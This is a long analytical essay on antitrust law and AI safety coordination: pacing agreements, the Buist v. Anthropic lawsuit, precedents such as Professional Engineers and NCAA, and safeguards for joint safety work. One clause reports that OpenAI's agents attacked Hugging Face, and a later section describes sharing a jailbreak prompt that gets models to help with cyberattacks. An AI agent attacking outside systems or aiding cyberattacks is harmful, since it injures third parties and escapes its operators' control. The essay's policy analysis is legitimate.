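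UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which rivals also slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, and that their response depends on how the prize is divided.

### When car makers coordinated on quality

Rivals have colluded to hold quality down before. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about diesel exhaust. Their cars removed nitrogen oxides by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution, and a bigger tank allowed more thorough cleaning between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges. The agreement assured each company that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it.

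In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted some of the cooperation, telling the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it.

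In a similar American case, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete over pollution controls. The carmakers shared patents free of charge, so none could gain an advantage by inventing a better device, and they allegedly agreed on common dates for installing the devices. According to the complaint, they told California in 1964 that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers had controls ready for the 1966 models. The companies settled later that year without admitting guilt or paying a fine, so no court tested the claims.

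In both cases, engineers met to work on a real technical problem that affected the public. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Antitrust Division, sees the same danger in AI. According to Clubic, he warned that providers that agreed not to deploy safety measures could be accused of manipulating quality. The 1964 episode also suggests that an outsider with a working safeguard might expose such an agreement, because the other providers would find it hard to claim that no safeguard is feasible.

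### Joint safety bodies in other industries

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, circulates reports of incidents, and tells chief executives how their plants compare with others. Its ratings affect insurance premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's improvement.

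INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the government regulator, which tightened its own rules after the same accident. Nuclear operators were also mostly local monopolies at first, so they lost no customers by helping one another. Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety did not deteriorate when plants later moved from regulated utilities to owners selling in competitive markets, and that it improved on some measures.

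The chemical industry's record is worse. American producers launched the Responsible Care programme after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that the programme's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so companies could join for the reputation and change little.

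AI providers resemble the nuclear operators in that a disaster at one could bring strict regulation on all. But AI providers compete directly for customers, and the White House accord has no penalties, much like the early Responsible Care programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on whether voluntary measures shared by several developers are effective in the long run.

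### Which agreements help?

If providers agree on a minimum amount of testing, none gains an advantage by skipping it, and each can still do more. But the minimum can become a maximum. Suppose competition would lead each provider to test for ten weeks, and their joint standard requires only five. If every provider comes to expect the others to stop at five weeks and does the same, the standard lowers safety. The German car makers similarly came to treat the legal limit as a target. Members therefore need to be free to exceed the standard and to tell customers that they have.

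An agreement to limit disclosure could do as much damage as an agreement not to test. Suppose both providers in the market that rewards safety promise to publish no test results. Testing still costs 10 but no longer wins any customers, so each provider stops testing, although neither promised to.

Sharing incident data will probably make models safer, even if providers search a little less for problems themselves. In the earlier example, four providers each found 40 percent of the jailbreaks and together found 87 percent. If sharing led each to search less and find only 20 percent, together they would still find 59 percent, more than the 40 percent each had found alone. The data should cover what went wrong and how to fix it, but not how close each provider is to its next model, since that could tempt a leader to take less care over safety.

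Agreeing to delay new models can improve safety if providers use the time for safety work and can check that the others are waiting too, but agreeing to delay safeguards reduces it. For instance, providers might agree to introduce a new protection against jailbreaks only when all of them are ready, perhaps so that customers meet the same rules everywhere. A provider that finished early would then have to leave its users and the public exposed until the others were ready, and none would have much reason to finish early.

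## Is it legal for rival providers to agree to slow down?

In a pacing agreement, model providers agree to improve or release their models more slowly than competition would lead them to. Even if it made models safer, such an agreement could break US antitrust law, because competitors would be deciding together what to make and when to sell it. No court was known to have ruled on a pacing agreement by early December 2026, but four subscribers had sued the leading providers over an alleged one.

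### The proposals and the replies

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could build its own successor without human help. The company expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a market leader was publicly offering to stop work on its most lucrative products if its competitors stopped too.

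In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he published it then because AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety research could follow, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

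Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give independent evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access to its systems that an employee has. He compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on development. For instance, a model able to break into software by itself might have to pass certain tests before its developer trains it further or releases it. Developers might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, undemocratic governments would join, with international inspections.

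Amodei saw that the second step raised a legal problem. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and mentioned antitrust waivers in a footnote. He thought the government would have to issue a narrow waiver for some of the companies' talks but would not have to take part in them.

His rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company had been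 working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division also known as xAI. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

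The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to the "shortcut" of doing so together.

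SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge refused to separate it. That refusal does not by itself settle whether Grok subscribers must arbitrate. By early December there was no public report of a motion to dismiss.

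Arbitration often forces each customer to bring a claim alone. Suppose slower improvement made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less for a year. Each subscriber would lose $12, or $36 after damages are tripled, which is too little to justify a separate claim. Ten million subscribers suing together could claim $360 million. SpaceXAI has another reason to want to leave. Under US law, each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all the damage the conspiracy causes, so SpaceXAI, whose chatbot had 2.3 percent of visits in September, could end up paying for the losses of ChatGPT's customers.

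On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta for nearly the opposite reason. They asked a California court to block further development of the most advanced models under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If they won, the companies could stop together without much antitrust risk, because obeying a court order is not a conspiracy.

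### Did the companies agree to anything?

An agreement can be illegal even if the companies make it in public. The subscribers' theory resembles *Interstate Circuit*, the case of the cinema chain's letter to film distributors. But those distributors then imposed the restrictions the letter proposed, while the AI companies' replies were much vaguer. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which Holland & Knight note a company can do without coordinating with its competitors. When he said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, he was talking about "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean testing and reporting rather than slowing down.

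None of the public statements sets a release date, a penalty or a limit on computing power. Without such terms, a company could not tell whether a rival was keeping to the agreement. The plaintiffs can reply that the companies could have settled terms during their weeks of private talks. But the talks OpenAI has confirmed were about a standards body, which companies can plan without agreeing to slow down.

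The companies' later conduct also makes a broad agreement less plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models ten days after the essay, and new top models in November. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so because of that model's test results. These releases would not be a complete defence, since an agreement can violate section 1 even if nobody carries it out.

To get past a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs only have to make an agreement plausible. In 2015 passengers sued American, Delta, Southwest and United, claiming the airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats, partly through public remarks about "capacity discipline". A judge let that case proceed in 2016. The *Buist* plaintiffs have more explicit statements, because the executives said they agreed with one another, but weaker evidence that anyone then slowed down.

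They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The first point is weak, since a company that wanted to obey the law would also ask what it allowed. The second depends on what the companies went ahead with, and only their internal records can show that.

Even if nobody accepted Amodei's proposal, the FTC could in principle challenge it as an invitation to collude, under a different statute. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a conference call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. Amodei's proposal is easier to defend because he openly asked for government approval of the parts that might be illegal.

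### Is slower improvement a reduction in output?

An agreement to slow development could violate antitrust law even if each provider kept selling more tokens every month, because the law also protects competition over quality and innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a limit on the pace of development as a limit on output. The Justice Department relied on a similar theory in its 1969 case against American carmakers, but the case settled before a court ruled on it.

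Delaying a better product can also reduce sales. Suppose a better model would make every unit in the earlier market worth $2 more to buyers. At the competitive price of $2, they would buy 100 units instead of 80, and their gain would rise from $320 to $500 per period. An agreement to delay the model would therefore cost buyers $180 for each period of delay, even if no provider raised its price.

Mark Zuckerberg responded to Amodei's call without endorsing it. According to Clubic, he contrasted giving up on making better cars with refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. A court might accept that distinction for an agreement to delay a model with a known fault, but it is harder to apply to a general slowdown, which would also delay models that turned out to be safe.

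### Which test would a court use?

If a court saw the agreement simply as a promise to restrict output, it could condemn it as illegal per se, without considering the safety reasons for it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead cites, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output this way. But the companies can find some hope in the case, because the Court instead applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised college football. It did so because teams have to agree on some rules to have a sport to sell. The NCAA still lost, because its limits had raised prices and reduced the number of televised games.

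The companies would therefore want to show that their agreement lets them offer something they could not offer separately. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow capabilities with a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the companies had made their position harder to defend by talking about a slowdown. He thinks competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. The companies could have emphasised shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. But better wording would not protect them if their emails showed that the protocols were a pretext for slowing down.

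Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. The table combines Felstead's assessment with Holland & Knight's view of outside evaluators.

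| Arrangement | What connects the rivals | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider decides for itself whether to pause | Public pressure | Low |
| Each admits outside evaluators but sets its own timetable | Nothing, if the evaluators keep each company's information secret | Low |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses | One provider's failed test can stop another's work | Moderate |
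| Providers promise one another to pause | A direct commitment to restrict supply | High, possibly illegal per se |

As Felstead points out, the features that make a pause effective, including firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an agreement. A vague promise is safer in court but gives a company little reason to believe that its rivals are slowing down.

### Why public safety is a difficult defence

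Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to weigh the safety benefits. The main precedent against weighing them is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that the ban protected the public because competing on price would lead engineers to do dangerous work.

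The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already chosen competition, so a court could ask only whether an agreement helped or harmed competition, and an industry that wanted an exception should ask Congress for one. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous.

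The *Buist* plaintiffs say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. On this view, AI companies could not justify an agreement to slow down by saying that racing makes them careless.

The Court was similarly strict in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean better representation. The Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, however worthy its aim.

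Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat frontier AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who have no part in any sale. A bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the companies' argument for different treatment would depend largely on the size of the danger.

Companies defending a safety agreement in court have a better chance if they can present safety as a benefit to competition. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered an agreement by MIT and the Ivy League universities not to compete for students through financial aid. It ordered a fuller hearing, partly because the agreement might have given poorer students more choice by spreading the aid among more of them. AI companies could similarly argue that joint testing gives cautious customers, such as hospitals, products they would otherwise be afraid to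 buy, but this argument would be much weaker for a general slowdown.

### The argument that preventing a catastrophe promotes competition

According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that agreements increase output and promote competition when they prevent a catastrophic risk. He also argues that such agreements are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to accept a restriction that is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it.

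For example, two providers might jointly test whether their new models can help someone make a biological weapon, and agree not to release either model during the four weeks of testing, so that the delay supports the test. If they instead agreed to halve their computing power for a year and added a small research programme, the delay would be the main purpose of the agreement, so the defence would probably fail.

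Lawrence's claim about output can be true over a long enough period. Suppose buyers gain $500 per period if the companies race and $320 if they slow down. Racing carries a 2 percent chance per period of a disaster that would end the market, and slowing down halves that chance. If future gains count as much as present ones, buyers can expect a total gain of $25,000 from racing and $32,000 from slowing down. But with a discount factor of 0.95 per period, racing is worth about $7,250 to them and slowing down about $5,380. A judge would have to choose between risk estimates on which experts disagree widely. The calculation also leaves out the harm to people outside the market.

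The companies would also have to show that they needed to act together. A 2023 open letter with many thousands of signatures asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did. Felstead agrees with Anthropic that a lone pause would mostly change who leads. The plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone in 2026, though only for weeks. But if the companies prove that competition prevents them from slowing down alone, their argument comes close to the defence that the Court rejected in 1978. They would do better to show that a joint project produces something none could produce alone, such as a test based on every company's incident reports.

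Roger Alford thinks the companies want an exemption because they don't want to slow down alone while rivals advance at full speed, Clubic reports. His warning about companies manipulating quality is compatible with Lawrence's argument, because Alford is concerned with agreements to hold back safety measures, while Lawrence is defending agreements to adopt them. A real pacing agreement could include both kinds of terms.

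### Has any subscriber been harmed?

To win damages, subscribers have to show that the agreement has already caused them a loss, but a threatened loss is enough for an injunction. The *Buist* plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay, when there had been little time for a loss to occur.

Subscribers would also need to show how quickly ChatGPT or Claude would have improved without the agreement. This is hard because both companies released better and cheaper models soon after the essay. OpenAI also paused some training because of its own security incidents, and subscribers can't recover losses from those pauses, which would have happened without the agreement. If the damages claim fails for lack of harm, the court may say little about whether pacing agreements are legal.

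The government can sue over an agreement without showing that it harmed any particular customer. Clubic describes how a government investigation could last for years, require millions of pages of documents and end without any finding of wrongdoing. State attorneys general could bring their own cases even if federal officials chose not to. A company's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise against an agreement even if they expected to defend it successfully.

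### Can the companies ask for rules together?

Competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this protection in *Noerr* (1961), where railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed* (2026).

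The July statement was largely a request to government, so signing it should be protected. A judge could still admit it as evidence of what the companies later intended. It is weak evidence of an agreement between them, because the signatories were employees and said competition was preventing a slowdown.

The protection does not cover a slowdown that the companies impose while they wait for a law. The Washington lawyers in the 1990 case also wanted the government to act, but they lost because their boycott restricted competition before the government acted. In *Allied Tube*, the steel-pipe makers could not claim this protection for packing a private association with their supporters, even though many governments adopted the association's code. OpenAI and Anthropic can jointly ask Congress to cap computing power, but they can't safely adopt the cap together before Congress acts.

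### Would European law help?

EU law leaves more room to consider public benefits, but to use the exemption in Article 101(3), the companies would have to prove that they meet all four of its conditions.

In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement between washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing the least efficient machines, a precedent that may help AI providers. The Commission counted the reduction in pollution as a benefit, even though much of it went to people who were not buying a washing machine. The manufacturers remained free to compete on price and to make better machines. An agreement between AI providers not to release models that fail a specific safety test would look similar. A general slowdown would not, because it would hold back the best models rather than remove the worst.

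Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, some benefits to society can count in an agreement's favour, provided that the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the affected market. Millions of Europeans use frontier models and would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, so that condition may be easy to meet. Measuring the benefit would be harder. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority opposed a joint plan to close five coal-fired power stations because it valued the cleaner air at less than the expected rise in electricity prices. The authority had data on pollution and health, but there are no comparable data on how much a six-month delay would reduce the risk from AI.

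Article 101(3)'s requirement that enough competition remain may be the hardest of its conditions to meet. Customers have gained mostly from better models, so leading companies that agreed on how fast to improve their models would restrict their most important form of competition. Article 101(3) therefore offers a better defence for a narrow safety standard than US law does, but it would do little for a broad slowdown. It also would not protect the companies from a US lawsuit.

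### Rivals outside the agreement

Amodei's second step would cover only companies in democratic countries, and he wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper *China Daily* objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Anthropic itself had described a meaningful pause, in its June essay, as one that includes well-resourced developers in several countries.

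Developers outside the agreement limit how long a slowdown can work. If the best open-weight developers were four months behind and kept their current pace while the American leaders slowed to half speed, they would catch up in eight months. It would take longer if they depended on copying the leaders, because there would be less to copy. Once they caught up, further restraint by the leaders would no longer hold back the most capable model available.

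Outsiders also give each member a stronger reason to leave. In the earlier market that rewards speed, a provider that secretly skips the tests gains 5 once and loses 15 in every later period, so an agreement to test needs a δ of only 0.25. Now suppose outsiders take x from each provider that delays its model for testing, and nothing from one that doesn't. Cheating then gains 5 + x and costs only 15 − x per period later, so the agreement holds only if

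δ ≥ (5 + x)/20.

If outsiders take 5 from each careful provider, the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.5. If they take 10, δ must be at least 0.75. If they take 15, the agreement cannot hold, because testing leaves each provider no better off than racing.

Strong competitors outside the agreement would both help and hurt the companies' case under the rule of reason. The agreement would do less harm to competition if customers could easily move to DeepSeek or another open-weight model, but the slowdown would then also do less for safety, which weakens the reason for allowing it. If the court applied the per se rule, these competitors would make no difference.

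Including Chinese companies would make a slowdown more effective but harder to police, because each side would need to inspect data centres in the other's country. Private companies can't arrange that. Governments could do it by treaty and turn the limits into law, which would remove most of the antitrust problem. Holland & Knight consider this third step of Amodei's plan the most distant and speculative. A treaty also would not let governments withdraw open-weight models that developers had already released.

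## What safeguards could allow safety cooperation without a cartel?

Others had proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies before Amodei did. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier that year. No such exemption was known to have become law by early December.

Amodei's own request met immediate resistance, including Ferguson's warning about "moat-digging". Two Senate Republicans also rejected the idea on 15 September, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill the same day.

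Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He said on 17 September that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting", but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Amodei, however, had publicly asked for a narrow waiver.

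Two former enforcers think the companies need no antitrust exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, as Mondaq reports. Supporters of an exemption reply that fear of a lawsuit alone can stop lawful cooperation, a point made in a Lawfare article.

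The strength of that reply depends on how likely a provider is to lose an antitrust case. Suppose sharing safety data would save a provider $10 million, but it might have to pay the $360 million in tripled damages from the earlier subscription example. If it sees a 5 percent chance of losing, the expected cost is $18 million and it stays out. At 1 percent, the expected cost is $3.6 million and it takes part. Khan and Kanter are in effect saying that the chance is low for genuine safety work.

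The November elections probably made compulsory rules more likely than a waiver. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of advanced models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

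### What the existing tools protect

Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they carry out a plan. The department may answer that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects the risk of a refusal to say has deterred AI companies from asking, because such an answer would leave them more exposed than before. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and customers and state attorneys general can still sue.

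The US Department of Justice relaunched its business review letter programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation" to companies. On 5 August it withdrew its 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, treat the two events as evidence of the value and limits of such guidance. A company can't treat a letter as permanent, but this one stood for 38 years, so its withdrawal hardly makes the programme useless.

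The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research stronger protection. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the project can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. In the example above, this would cut the potential damages to $120 million. At a 5 percent chance of losing, the expected cost would fall to $6 million, and the provider would take part.

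Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint tests of models and shared methods for measuring their reliability. The act excludes exchanges of price and sales data that the joint project doesn't need, and agreements that restrict what members sell, so it may not cover a development pause. Its main protection is for people making or performing a contract, which makes informal cooperation less secure.

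The act also covers organisations that write technical standards, if they are open, balance the interests involved and offer a right of appeal. This could help the safety authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, but the protection does not extend to the companies taking part in such an organisation.

In a 2014 policy statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said that well-designed exchanges of technical information about security threats, such as malware signatures, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress went further in 2015 by exempting companies from antitrust law when they share threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Sharing information about a jailbreak that helps criminals write malware fits this framework fairly well, but agreeing on how fast to develop models does not. Mondaq warns that even discussing release timing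 or training investment comes closer to violating antitrust law.

Woodward said in September 2026 that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 statement for AI. In February the agencies had also asked for comments on new general guidance to replace the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024. In March Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, called clear and stable guidance a "critical feature" of enforcement (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). By early December the agencies were not known to have published a replacement.

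Reviving the old text would do little to help AI companies. It protected collaborations whose participants had a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, and it separately protected joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that a project among the leading developers would meet either test.

### Felstead's proposals and the objections

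Felstead's most ambitious proposal is to amend the research act to cover safety pauses. A pause would qualify only if it responded to a defined danger, had a time limit, and followed a transparent, reviewable process. He also supports an exemption for sharing information, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one, which would protect any exchange meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk".

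That wording could also protect messages that reduce competition. Suppose a provider tells its rivals that a failed safety test will delay its next model by two months. The message concerns a risk, but the rivals also learn from it that they can postpone their own releases without losing customers. The draft would let the government seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct. An injunction could stop such messages but would not compensate customers for the delay.

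If Congress does nothing, Felstead proposes that the agencies issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety work, or invite developers to request business reviews. He also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act for future study. Section 708 allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the Covid pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive agreement would achieve the purpose, and each agreement expires after a fixed term.

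Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an exemption. They call the companies' request "a ruse" and favour putting structure around safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is less hostile to the companies but agrees that existing law leaves them more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

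The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a small group of antitrust experts in November. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption and that the most common view was that guidance would be useful. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers anonymously, so the results cannot show what antitrust experts in general think.

One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, arguing that they have no expertise in safety and could soon face requests to weigh other social goals too. That expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a law.

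### Rules for joint safety work

Whichever legal route companies use, the design of a joint safety project affects how easily cooperation could spread to prices and release plans. First, independent staff should collect the data so that members never see one another's submissions. The staff should also request as little data as possible, to limit what could leak.

US agencies once said they would not normally challenge a survey of health care prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five providers, none with more than a quarter of the weighted total. They withdrew this guidance in 2023, after an official warned that software could extract useful information from old and pooled data. AI companies would exceed the one-quarter limit anyway for any figure weighted by enterprise spending, since Menlo estimates that Anthropic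 alone receives 55 percent of that spending.

Delay is also less reliable than it looks, because the delay needed to prevent collusion depends heavily on δ. For the three firms in the earlier example, holding the data back for eight months would be enough if the monthly δ is 0.95, but it would take 41 months if δ is 0.99.

Open membership prevents founders from using a project to shut out rivals, and limiting each company's votes prevents the kind of packing that decided the *Allied Tube* vote. Membership can't be entirely open if the project handles dangerous information, but published security requirements and an independent appeal would make it harder to reject a newcomer simply for being a competitor.

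Public minutes help customers and excluded rivals notice when a discussion moves beyond safety. They should record decisions and reasons but leave out members' plans, since competitors can also use public documents to signal to each other. Government observers can stop an improper discussion as it happens, but their presence doesn't make an agreement legal. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

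An expiry date forces members to justify an agreement again with new evidence. It can also interrupt useful work, as happened when the 2015 cybersecurity law lapsed at the end of September 2025 and Congress took six weeks to restore it. A joint standard should set a minimum that members may exceed. Requiring a model to pass a certain test is safer than forbidding its release before a certain date, because a test requirement still lets a company that does the safety work faster release first.

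### A jailbreak and a training limit

The table applies these rules to two agreements, one to share jailbreaks and one to limit the computing power used in any single training run.

| Safeguard | Sharing a jailbreak | Agreeing a maximum training run |
|---|---|---|
| Independent staff | Remove the sender's name and any reference to unreleased models | Inspect each run and report only whether it broke the limit |
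| Aggregation and delay | Send technical details at once, publish only pooled totals | Keep computing plans secret, but report violations quickly |
| Open membership | Any developer or host that can keep the details secure | More members make the limit more effective but leave customers fewer alternatives |
| Public minutes | Publish once members have had time to fix the flaw | Publish the limit and the evidence for it |
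| Government observers | Useful for serious threats | Needed, but no defence without a law |
| Expiry date | Periodic review of the scheme | Limit ends unless new evidence supports renewal |
| Minimum without a maximum | Each member may do more | Impossible, since the limit is itself a maximum |

Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that makes several companies' models help with a cyberattack. It sends the prompt and a possible fix to the independent staff, who pass both on to every member that day. Google and OpenAI learn how to protect their users but nothing about Anthropic's next release. Each company decides for itself what to change. Members might still agree to keep the flaw from their customers indefinitely. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a similar deadline would suit most jailbreaks.

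A training limit is much harder to reconcile with competition. Independent staff can keep each company's capacity confidential, and good governance can keep the restriction from spreading to prices, but the limit would still stop every member from building a larger and possibly better model.

The effect of a limit on prices also depends on what it restricts. In the earlier market, three firms that could each supply 20 units sold 60 in total at $4. If they agreed to hold fewer chips, so that each could supply only 15, the price would rise to $5.50. A limit on the size of a training run would not raise the price, because the firms could use the spare chips to serve customers.

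A conditional rule would restrict competition less. Members could agree that anyone may exceed the limit after passing specified safety and security tests, so they would still compete to pass them first. This resembles a product standard, and Felstead's proposed amendment might cover it. Under current law, though, companies would take a serious risk by adopting it without the government.

### Rules made by the government

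A law can impose a training limit on every developer in the country without any agreement among them. It also binds companies that would have refused to join an agreement, so they can't leave caution to their competitors.

The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). They would have to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept independent reviews. Companies that only use other developers' models would have the lightest duties (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). An earlier draft from the same legislators included fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A year of fines at that maximum would total $365 million, less than 1 percent of revenue for a provider that earns $50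 billion.

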